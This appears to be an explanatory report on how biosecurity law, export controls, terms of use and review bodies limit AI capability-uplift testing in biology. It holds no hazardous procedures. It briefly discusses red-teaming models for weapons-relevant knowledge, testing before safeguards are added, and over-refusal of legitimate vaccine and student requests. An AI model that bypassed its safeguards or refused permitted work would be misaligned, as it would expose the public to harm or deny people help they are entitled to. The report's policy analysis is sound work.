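# Biosecurity limits on AI evaluation: what capability-uplift testing may and may not include

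## What capability-uplift testing is and why the test itself can do harm

Capability-uplift testing measures how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the resources they already had, such as internet search. In biology, AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers use it to find out whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help someone cause harm with a pathogen or a toxin. A realistic test of dangerous knowledge tends to contain some of that knowledge or make a model produce it. Laws, review committees and professional norms therefore limit what testers may ask, keep and publish.

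A small experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, illustrates uplift without using dangerous material. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. Each received a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, carrying a gene for proinsulin (the precursor of insulin) joined to a gene for a green fluorescent protein. They had three days to get the plasmid into the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli*, grow the bacteria, make them produce the protein and prepare a sample for chemical confirmation. Five people could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group finished, compared with three in the ChatGPT group.

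The success rate rose from 20% to 60%, an uplift of 40 percentage points. That figure deserves little weight. If the model had made no difference and four of the ten people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would have put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The paper reports one further success in the internet group on the second attempt, which should make two of five, but it gives the total as three.

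The study's design is more useful than its result. The comparison group had internet access, because much of biology is already online and a model that only repeats it adds little. Participants also had to do the lab work rather than just describe it. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the term "real uplift" for a gain in practical ability, since a person can have a correct written procedure and still fail to carry it out in the lab.

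### Methods and domains

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most capable AI models, sorted these tests by method and domain in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2024).

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model and usually by software. It is easy to repeat, but no human user takes part, so testers can only infer uplift from the score. In a red-team exercise, people probe a model as an adversary would and adapt to its responses, which makes the exercise well suited to finding risks that benchmark designers did not anticipate. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who do not, as at Los Alamos. It is the only one of the three methods that measures uplift directly, and it can take months to plan and run. The Forum lists 18 public evaluations from 2023 and 2024 but does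 not claim the list is complete. Twelve used a benchmark, six used a red-team exercise and six used a controlled study, and some of them combined two methods. Much of the public evidence about uplift from those years was therefore indirect.

The taxonomy also has four domains:

- **Scientific knowledge** covers general biological facts and concepts.
- **Scientific reasoning** covers multi-step research work, such as reviewing a literature or interpreting a graph.
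- **Hazardous biological knowledge** is the detailed, specialist knowledge that a particular step in creating a biological threat requires. The Forum divides that process into ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification.
- **Automated processes** covers work that a model can carry out by itself, on a computer or through laboratory equipment.

Questions about hazardous knowledge bear most directly on misuse, but they are also the most dangerous for a tester to leave unsecured, whereas questions about general cell biology endanger nobody.

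### Information hazards and dual-use research

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A pathogen's genetic sequence is an obvious example, but Bostrom also includes general ideas that a capable reader can develop alone, and notes that just showing something is possible can encourage others to try it.

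Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard explains how a test question can do harm even if everything in it is already public, a fact testers sometimes cite in its defence. Someone who wants to do harm must search among a very large number of possible methods, most of them poor, and anyone who points to the potent ones shortens that search. Visibly trying to conceal an idea can also draw attention to it, because the attempt suggests that the idea is valuable. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious such harms are, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether a test should include it.

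Biologists faced this problem before language models existed. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink Report, described biotechnology as a "dual use" dilemma because the techniques that serve medicine can also serve bioterrorism. For instance, some methods for developing live vaccines also have offensive applications. The committee thought that nobody could draw a categorical line in advance between legitimate and forbidden research, and that it would be futile to restrict access to pathogens and techniques the way governments restrict access to fissile material.

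The National Research Council's committee preferred review to prohibition. It proposed that seven types of "experiments of concern" require approval from the biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant-DNA research at some 400 US institutions. The seven types included experiments that make an infectious agent more lethal or make vaccines ineffective. The council's committee also wanted scientists and government agencies to have channels for alerting each other to potential problems.

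US policy later called the most worrying part of this work dual-use research of concern. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, gives the definition from the 2012 federal policy. The definition covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The words "reasonably" and "directly" narrow the definition considerably, since with enough ingenuity a person could misuse almost any biology.

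The official vocabulary has since changed. A 2026 notice from the National Institutes of Health, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, announced a policy that prohibits federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the new policy replaces the earlier dual-use rules and treats information hazards as something that can contribute to a project's potential harm. The dual-use concept remains useful for AI. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues use the established categories of worrying research to derive the capabilities that testers should look for in a model.

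Biosafety levels grade laboratories from 1 to 4 by how well they contain microbes. Level 1 is an ordinary bench for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is a sealed suite for the most dangerous pathogens. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of novices working with and without models in a level 2 laboratory, which suits agents of moderate risk.

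Select agents are pathogens and toxins that US regulations list as potentially severe threats to human, animal or plant health. Laboratories generally must register with the government before holding them. Pannu and colleagues consider such lists useful for controlling access to whole organisms, but recommend that AI evaluations assess capabilities instead, because a list cannot cover new risks in advance.

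### Four points at which a test can do harm

Writing test questions can do harm before anyone runs a model. To write a probing question about hazardous knowledge, an expert has to work out which obstacle would stop an attacker and what would remove it. One such question may reveal little, but several hundred, sorted by stage, show where the difficulties lie, even without the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from March 2025, recommends that the public report of a benchmark include one example question with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed.

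Producing the answer brings a different risk. Developers run many capability tests before they add safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model knows. The model may therefore write out the text that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Even if each fact in the answer is public, the compilation may be new. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, told the news outlet Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he saw a stark difference between receiving all the information in one synthesis and hunting for the pieces, probably without success.

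Human participants keep whatever they learn from a model's answers, and laboratory work adds the risk of an accident. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore put safety first among their criteria for choosing a task. They require that the task use no hazardous material and that no probable mistake could create any. The problem is worse for specialised models that design biological sequences, because testers can currently confirm that a design works only by making it. Pannu and colleagues report that this risk led the US government to request "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which replace the dangerous task with a harmless one.

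Storing the files from a finished test creates a third exposure, and the grades in them add to the risk. A model's answer to a hard laboratory problem may be wrong, and a novice often cannot tell. Once an expert has marked the answer correct, anyone who steals the file gets both the answer and the assurance that it works. An answer key creates the same risk, even if no model is involved. The Forum places private evaluation datasets in its most restricted category, open only to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision.

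Publishing the result reaches the widest audience and cannot be reversed. A bare score usually gives little help to an attacker, but a report that names a model as both capable and poorly guarded identifies the tool to use. The Forum therefore advises against drawing undue attention to such models, and it advises similar caution about findings that confirm a specific new threat. However, Pannu and colleagues note that some companies have withheld the content of their biosecurity evaluations as an information hazard, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what a reported score measures. As a compromise, the Forum sets out reporting tiers that range from public disclosure, through sharing within a trusted network of vetted agencies, developers and researchers, to private disclosure.

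### The cost of not testing

A developer that ran no tests would avoid all of these dangers but would have no sound basis for deciding when a model needs safeguards. Many developers have adopted safety frameworks that, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them in a brief on biosafety thresholds, set levels of capability at which a model may require more scrutiny or protection. Developers cannot apply these thresholds without measuring whether a model has reached them.

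Pannu and colleagues want evaluations of the most serious risks to take place before deployment, while a developer can still restrict access or change the model. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it cannot take them back. Pannu and colleagues also point out that biosecurity specialists would want to know if most biological models lacked the capabilities of concern. Without measurement, a cautious developer may restrict a harmless model, which would then refuse legitimate and harmless requests from vaccine researchers and students, a problem known as over-refusal.

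Transformer's article reports that the gravest warnings about the underlying danger rest on limited evidence and that experts still disagree about how worried to be. That uncertainty is a reason to test, but it does not make every test acceptable. Anyone proposing a test has to justify its hazardous content by the decision the result will inform, and some decisions require much less hazardous content than others.

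### What a model decides and what it can do

How much hazardous content a test needs depends largely on which property of the model it measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* defines safety evaluations as measuring "capabilities or behaviors", and in biology the two are distinct. A model's meta-behaviour is how it handles a request: whether it refuses, flags the request, judges the request's risk or states its own confidence. Its capability is what it can explain or carry out.

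When a model refuses to help with a hazardous step, the tester learns how it handled that request but almost nothing about whether it could have answered. The refusal may not even come from the model, since a provider-side filter, software outside the model that blocks requests or answers, can produce the same result. Compliance does not prove capability either, because a model that agrees to help may produce confident nonsense.

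The distinction also changes which harms a tester must plan for. A tester studying a decision needs the request and a record of what the model did with it, and can cut off the output before any technical detail appears. Refusal benchmarks can work this way, although a badly chosen set of requests still creates an attention hazard. When the tester is studying capability, a person or an automated grader has to examine the technical content of the answer. The tester must then either handle hazardous material under strict control or substitute a harmless or less harmful task that needs the same skill.

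## What the law forbids, requires and leaves open

Most law on biological weapons governs physical things, such as organisms, toxins and laboratory equipment, so a test of written questions and answers falls outside much of it. However, export controls and some criminal offences cover information. Newer statutes also require the largest AI developers to assess and report dangerous capabilities, and a model provider's terms of use bind anyone who opens an account. The table gives the position in December 2026.

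| Subject | Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a test done only on a computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | States | Only if the work is part of developing a weapon |
| Materials | US criminal law on biological weapons | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Rarely, since the main offences need an agent, toxin or delivery system |
| Materials | US select agent rules | Anyone in the US who holds a listed agent | No |
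| Materials | US policy on high-risk life sciences research | Researchers and institutions with federal life sciences funding | It does not prohibit the test unless an "entity of concern" is involved |
| Materials | US policy on synthetic DNA | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | No, until someone orders DNA |
| Information | US export controls | Anyone who handles controlled technology | Yes |
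| AI developers | EU AI Act, California's SB 53 | The largest developers | Yes |
| Contract | Providers' terms of use | Account holders | Yes |

### Weapons, agents and toxins

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, a vaccine laboratory can lawfully hold an agent that would be unlawful in a weapons programme.

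Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention mentions neither research nor information. A government institute that questions a model in order to decide on safeguards has a protective purpose and holds no biological agent. If a state used a model's designs in a weapons programme, that work could count as development. A harder case would be a state that secretly collected expert-checked attack plans and called the collection defensive. The convention has no inspection system that would let other states check that claim.

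The convention leaves each state to bind its own citizens and companies. In the United States, section 175 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. It is a lesser offence to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by bona fide research or another peaceful purpose. Both offences require a physical object. The section also covers attempts and conspiracies. Text on a computer could be evidence of either, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the plan behind it.

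Besides registration, the select agent rules require a federal security check on laboratory staff. They cover some genetic material, such as nucleic acid that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not a sequence or procedure displayed on a screen.

### US research oversight

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that some US rules on risky biology apply only to federally funded research. Until recently, the main one was the 2024 policy on dual-use research and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent. It required review of certain laboratory experiments but only encouraged oversight of purely computational work, especially models that could directly enable the design of an enhanced pathogen or a novel agent.

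NIH (2025) planned to apply that policy to its grantees from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also targeted current funding. In a notice of 18 June, quoted on the University of Maine's research compliance page, NIH said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place.

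The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* complained that the administration had missed the 120-day deadline for the replacement policy and the 1 November 2025 deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work with a biological agent that carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible, and that could seriously harm society. Agencies may fund work that could have such an outcome only after an independent body has reviewed it.

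The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves an "entity of concern". Permitted work includes building models and software and using them to design novel agents. This permission no longer applies if a proposal includes plans to create the agent in a laboratory and the agent would meet the policy's definitions. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

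Research that is not prohibited may still be subject to procedural requirements. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must evaluate all its life sciences research, including bioinformatics, against the policy's categories, whoever funds the project. Investigators who apply for federal funds must also confirm their own assessment in writing.

It is unsettled whether a set of biology questions for a chatbot counts as life sciences research. Even if it does, a written answer does not fit the definition of a biological agent, which covers microorganisms, infectious material and their components. A team at a funded university should record that reasoning and ask the responsible institutional committee to confirm it, because an institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility. The policy encourages but does not require institutions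 without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, though failure to do so may affect their chances of later grants and contracts.

In December 2026 the policy is in force, but the system for carrying it out is still being set up. The policy gave officials until 17 November to establish the list of entities of concern, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review bodies. It gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. The suspension under the executive order continues until the guidance and the review mechanisms exist, so a team should ask its funder which rules currently apply.

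NIH's separate laboratory safety rules are also changing. A draft that NIH (2026) issued in August would extend them from recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids to biohazards more generally. They would still cover only research in laboratory settings, so they would not apply to a chatbot test.

### Ordering synthetic DNA

A test that begins on a computer may later move to a laboratory, where it will usually need DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy these products, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of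 DNA and RNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software, which will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

The policy takes effect in stages. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin on regulatory changes, gives NIH's deadlines as 13 July 2027 for synthetic DNA and RNA and 11 October 2027 for benchtop machines. Until then, NIH's existing requirements still apply. These come from a 2024 framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained that under this framework suppliers should screen each 200-nucleotide stretch of an order, with changes due on 13 October 2026.

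One of those changes would have made suppliers look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble something on a list. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, eleven days before the deadline, that the promised guidance had not appeared. The November policy then replaced the framework, so it is unclear how far the October changes apply in the interim. The next deadlines may slip too. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) quotes a *Science* report in which Drew Endy of Stanford University said NIST had much to do in little time and no certainty of funding.

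The November policy does not cover private laboratories or individuals, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, to cover them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US market-access requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Testers checking whether an AI agent would place a suspicious order should stop the agent before the purchase or arrange the exercise with the supplier beforehand, since a real order could trigger a report to the FBI.

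### Controls on information

Export controls are the public rules most likely to apply to a test done only on a computer. The US Export Administration Regulations cover "technology" as well as goods. For a listed pathogen, this includes information necessary to develop or produce it, but not general facts about the disease. The July 2026 research policy expressly leaves these regulations in force, so a project that satisfies the policy can still breach them.

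If a person in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign colleague there, the export regulations treat the release as an export to that colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Showing the colleague a document or having a conversation can be enough. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

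Two exclusions keep most academic work outside the regulations. One covers published information, and the other covers technology that arises from fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restriction on doing so. The fundamental research exclusion is poorly suited to biosecurity testing, because a team that keeps model answers confidential in case they are dangerous weakens its claim that it intends to publish them. A confidentiality agreement with the model's developer weakens that claim further.

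The first exclusion is uncertain as well, because a model may assemble an answer from published papers and the regulations do not address whether that answer is itself published. The team has a good argument that the exclusion applies if every element can be traced to a public source, but a much weaker one if the model supplied a missing step or an expert corrected the text. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which are stricter, apply to technical data about agents modified for use as weapons.

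Information offences usually depend on intent. Section 842(p) of the US criminal code makes it an offence to teach or distribute information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction if the person intends it to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. An honest evaluator has no such intent. British law is stricter, because section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Academic research can be a reasonable excuse, but the researcher would want a written record of the purpose before the model gives its first answer.

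The US has no law for biology like the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists. A tester can therefore create highly dangerous biological text without breaking any secrecy law, so safety depends heavily on the professional norms and review described in later sections.

### Duties to test and rights to redact

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can comply in several ways, one of which is to sign a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign must assess biological and other risks and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

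Under the code, the AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. If the developer has to publish a summary, it may remove whatever would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If the full report contains controlled technology, a US developer that sends it to Brussels is exporting that technology, so the national security exception may matter more in biology than in other fields.

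California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model, but the law does not prescribe any particular test.

Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if it could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. An uplift study with an internet-only comparison group therefore comes close to measuring the risk the statute defines.

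A developer may redact what it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These conditions make it harder for a developer to cite public safety to withhold a result that is embarrassing rather than dangerous.

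New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow California's law closely. It also allows redactions for trade secrets and public safety, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Redactions need to be checked separately against Illinois's SB 315, because those that California permits are not automatically valid in other states. The future of state AI laws is uncertain because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge those that conflict with federal policy.

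These statutes do not require universities or non-profit evaluators to test models, and they give outsiders no general right of access to them.

### Terms of use and the case for a safe harbour

An outside tester who uses a commercial model accepts the provider's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid using their models to develop biological weapons, and both forbid users to bypass safeguards, although Anthropic's policy allows testing that the company has authorised in advance. A biosecurity test can look like a breach of both rules. The provider usually responds by suspending the account, which can end a study halfway through, but it could also sue for breach of contract.

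Whether a breach of terms can also be a computer crime is less clear than it once looked. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the main federal hacking statute narrowly, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws in computers and software, so a study of the information a model can provide about pathogens may not qualify. Testers who run an openly downloadable model on their own machines have no account to lose, but the model's licence may still restrict what they do with it.

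In 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies offer a legal and a technical safe harbour for good-faith testing. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed agreed disclosure rules. The technical one was meant to protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting independent institutions vet researchers in advance. The group argued that fear of losing access discourages independent work and leaves companies to choose who examines them.

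Critics can reply that testers and attackers send a provider the same prompts, and that an attacker would also claim to be a researcher. Vetting researchers in advance addresses much of this problem, but it excludes the unaffiliated researchers whom a safe harbour might help most. Biology raises a further objection, because a company can fix a software flaw that a researcher reports, but a correct answer about a pathogen remains dangerous even after the researcher has reported it responsibly. A company also cannot waive criminal law or export controls.

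Signatories to the EU code of practice already promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions. One condition is that evaluators do not intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. This does not settle the central dispute in biology, because the parties may disagree about whether producing a hazardous answer is such an activity. An agreement that specifies the permitted categories of question and what happens to the answers protects a tester better than a general promise of good faith.

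### A worked example

Suppose a team at a US university wants to ask a commercial model detailed questions about a pathogen on the export control list and store the answers for experts to grade. One team member works on campus and is a foreign citizen without US permanent residence. The university receives federal life sciences grants.

The rules on materials raise no obstacle. The team holds no agent, orders no DNA and has a research purpose, which it should document.

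Because the project is computational, the main issue under the July 2026 research policy is whether it involves an entity of concern. The policy uses that phrase for research conducted in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. A foreign citizen on a US campus does not meet that description by nationality alone. That could change if they continued the work during a visit home to a country of concern.

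A team member's second job could also matter. According to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, the National Science Foundation plans to bar the use of its funds for research with organisations on certain government lists, or with their employees. The foundation intends to start in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, but its letter gave no exact date, and it is unclear whether the bar will cover existing grants. If the foundation funds the team, the university should check the member's outside appointments now.

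Export control is the hardest part. The university's export control officer would separate the planned questions that need only general or published knowledge from those that could elicit production technology. For the second group, the team has three lawful options: obtain a licence if the colleague's nationality requires one, establish that an exclusion applies, or ensure that the colleague never sees the answers. Storing the answers in a file the colleague cannot open is not a release, but leaving that file in a shared folder or discussing it at a group meeting risks one. The team should limit access by role rather than nationality, because only the graders need the text and singling out one colleague may create a discrimination problem.

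The team also needs the provider's written permission, and should read the confidentiality clause before signing. A clause that lets the provider block publication could remove the fundamental research exclusion the university was relying on.

Deleting each answer after an expert grades it would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a foreign colleague who sees the answers as they appear has already received them. If the study needs only the grades, one authorised person can read the answers and share only the scores. No published rule settles whether a model's synthesis of open literature counts as published, so a team that needs the full text should ask the Commerce Department for a ruling or treat the answers as controlled.

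## How a proposed test is reviewed

A lawful test can still draw out more hazardous detail than its purpose requires, and in most institutions nobody is responsible for catching this. Review committees at universities and hospitals oversee work with people, animals and laboratory materials, and a list of typed questions involves none of these. A team that wants an independent opinion on its questions usually has to arrange one itself.

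### Who reviews what

According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), institutional oversight of biomedical research rests on ethics boards, biosafety committees and animal care committees. A language-model test with no human participants and no organisms falls outside all three. The table omits the animal care committees and adds the other bodies that a tester may encounter.

| Body | Its job | Its role in a test with no people and no organisms |
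|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Protect research participants | None |
| Biosafety committee | Oversee laboratory work with genetic material | None |
| Institutional review entity | Identify research that could make a biological agent more dangerous | Can confirm that the test falls outside the federal policy |
| Federal funder | Check proposals and investigators' written statements | Can set conditions on its own grants |
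| Developer's reviewers | Whatever the company assigns them | Whatever the company decides |
| Journal or conference | Decide what to publish | Sees the work only after the test |

US ethics boards, formally called institutional review boards, protect the people researchers study. If a team measures how well nurses perform with a chatbot, the nurses are participants, but if the team only puts questions to the model, there are no participants for the board to protect. Experts who grade the answers are usually staff, although they become participants if the team also studies how they grade. Even when a board does review a study, under the federal rule it should not count the long-range effects of applying the resulting knowledge among the study's risks. A board can therefore approve a trial that treats its participants well without considering whether the answers would help an attacker.

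The biosafety committee becomes involved once someone follows a model's advice in the laboratory using genetic material the committee oversees, such as the plasmid in the Los Alamos study. The public can use freedom of information requests to obtain the incident reports that institutions send to NIH, so these reports should not include hazardous prompts.

The institutional review entity, which earlier dual-use policies required and the U.S. Government's July 2026 research policy retains, comes closest to having the right remit. It must have at least five members with life science expertise and no conflict of interest, and the institution must protect sensitive information, for instance with non-disclosure agreements. The policy also directs investigators to consider informational risks. But its definition of dangerous research requires a biological agent, so a text-only test falls outside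 it and the reviewers never consider the information hazard. The policy also does not require any member of the review entity to understand language models.

Federal funders check investigators' written statements and look for risky research that the investigators missed. They send possible cases of dangerous gain-of-function research to a single independent body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which investigators report no such research, so a team may have to explain why it declared an AI test exempt.

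Companies count as research institutions under the policy, so a developer with a federal life sciences grant has the same duties as a university. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explained that most privately funded work falls outside federal policy. The July 2026 policy leaves that gap to a working group and possible legislation. A developer without federal funding chooses its own reviewers, who work for the organisation that wants the result.

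Some outside review of developers has begun, but it happens after the company has asked its test questions and stored the answers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists one such review, in which Andrew Liu of SecureBio assesses the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio calls the review the first of its kind. A reviewer at that stage can judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions.

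Journals and conferences have the same timing problem. The July 2026 policy suggests, but does not require, that editors consider stricter review for manuscripts that describe potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and a paper about a chatbot would rarely fit that description. Large AI conferences such as NeurIPS let referees flag a submission for ethics review. An editor can ask the authors to remove an example, but several referees will already have read it by then.

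### Guidance that reviewers can use

The most detailed official guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is still a draft. Better known as AI 800-1, it was written by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, mainly for companies that build general-purpose models. Its guidelines are voluntary, so reviewers can cite them as good practice but cannot require anyone to follow them. Comments on this second draft closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and NIST appears not to have issued a final version. The draft drew on a 2023 executive order that, as Pannu and colleagues note, the incoming administration revoked in January 2025.

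The aim of testing is to measure misuse risk accurately without causing harm in the process. Before training a model, a developer should draw up threat profiles, each identifying who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that could follow. A reviewer can then ask which task on the profile each hazardous question corresponds to. A question that corresponds to none has no evident reason to be in the test.

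The U.S. AI Safety Institute also advises starting with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests that could show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, the developer moves on to more precise and costly tests. This order reduces hazard as well as expense, because the developer never has to ask the more revealing questions of a model that clearly fails the first tests. The benefit shrinks as models improve, because a strong model passes the first tests and the developer must still run the difficult ones. Passing the first tests is only weak evidence of danger, and the institute warns that more realistic tests may not confirm it.

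The institute's draft asks developers to document each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts and a representative part of the dataset. For a test of hazardous biological knowledge, that record is itself hazardous. The draft allows a developer to limit what it shares outside the company, for example by giving sensitive details only to national security authorities. Reviewers should therefore decide before the test which version of the record each reader will get.

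A month before that draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered a separate NIST request about chemical and biological models. Its *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) deals mainly with specialised models that analyse or design biological sequences, but two of its proposals are also useful for language models.

One method is "review-based" assessment, in which assessors judge a model without testing its outputs. They could use it to decide which models need testing. The centre would focus on models whose developers claim a worrying capability, and on those trained on highly sensitive biological data or with very large amounts of computing power.

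The other proposal is to reuse benchmarks that scientists built for ordinary research. The developers of ESM3, a model that works with protein sequences and structures, trained one version without sequences resembling potentially concerning viral proteins and compared it with a version that had seen them. They had both versions predict how mutations affect viral proteins and checked the predictions against existing laboratory results, so they needed no new experiments on viruses. Leaving out the sequences as a precaution made the model worse at this task without unduly reducing its performance on other proteins.

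A reused benchmark can still be harmful. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points out that a benchmark showing how well a model predicts vaccine-evading variants is as informative to someone planning misuse as it is to vaccine developers. The centre therefore wants developers of such evaluations to build the necessary cybersecurity alongside them. The protein datasets involved would also be of little use for testing a chatbot, but chatbot evaluators can still adopt the habit of looking for an existing measurement before creating a hazardous one.

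### Whether to widen formal review

Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have proposed in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research of concern should reflect the risks of new technologies, including AI. According to a summary in an edition of Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they also want those policies to acknowledge the benefits of genetically modifying viruses. Their proposal concerns virology, so it would not necessarily require a committee to review a chatbot test. But it supports the view that a review system designed around laboratory work now misses part of the risk.

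Another reason to involve the existing committees is their experience with dual-use review. Pannu and colleagues observe that biologists have used the established categories of worrying research to decide which experiments to oversee and what information to share publicly. AI developers have no comparable tradition, so a biosecurity reviewer may recognise a question as hazardous when a software engineer would consider it routine.

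The argument against widening review draws on reactions to the July 2026 policy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same report quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. In 2025, officials suspended 40 projects under the earlier executive order, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

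The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy combines broad definitions with severe penalties. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, dismisses such complaints, arguing that most of the policy's seven categories of dangerous research go back to the Fink Report of 2004, and that investigators know their science well enough to anticipate what an experiment will produce. The second argument is weaker for language models, since testers often run a capability test because they cannot predict the result.

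Researchers also disagree about how much risk there is to review. Hooker and her co-authors found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in method, and that the models then available posed no immediate risk. Their conclusion about risk applies to an earlier generation of models, so it cannot settle the matter now. Their criticism of methods is still relevant, because a badly designed test can create hazardous text without producing a reliable finding.

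Formal review has drawbacks specific to model testing. A developer may have only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a 90-day review could delay the release or, worse, lead the developer to skip the test. A larger committee also means more people may see the hazardous material.

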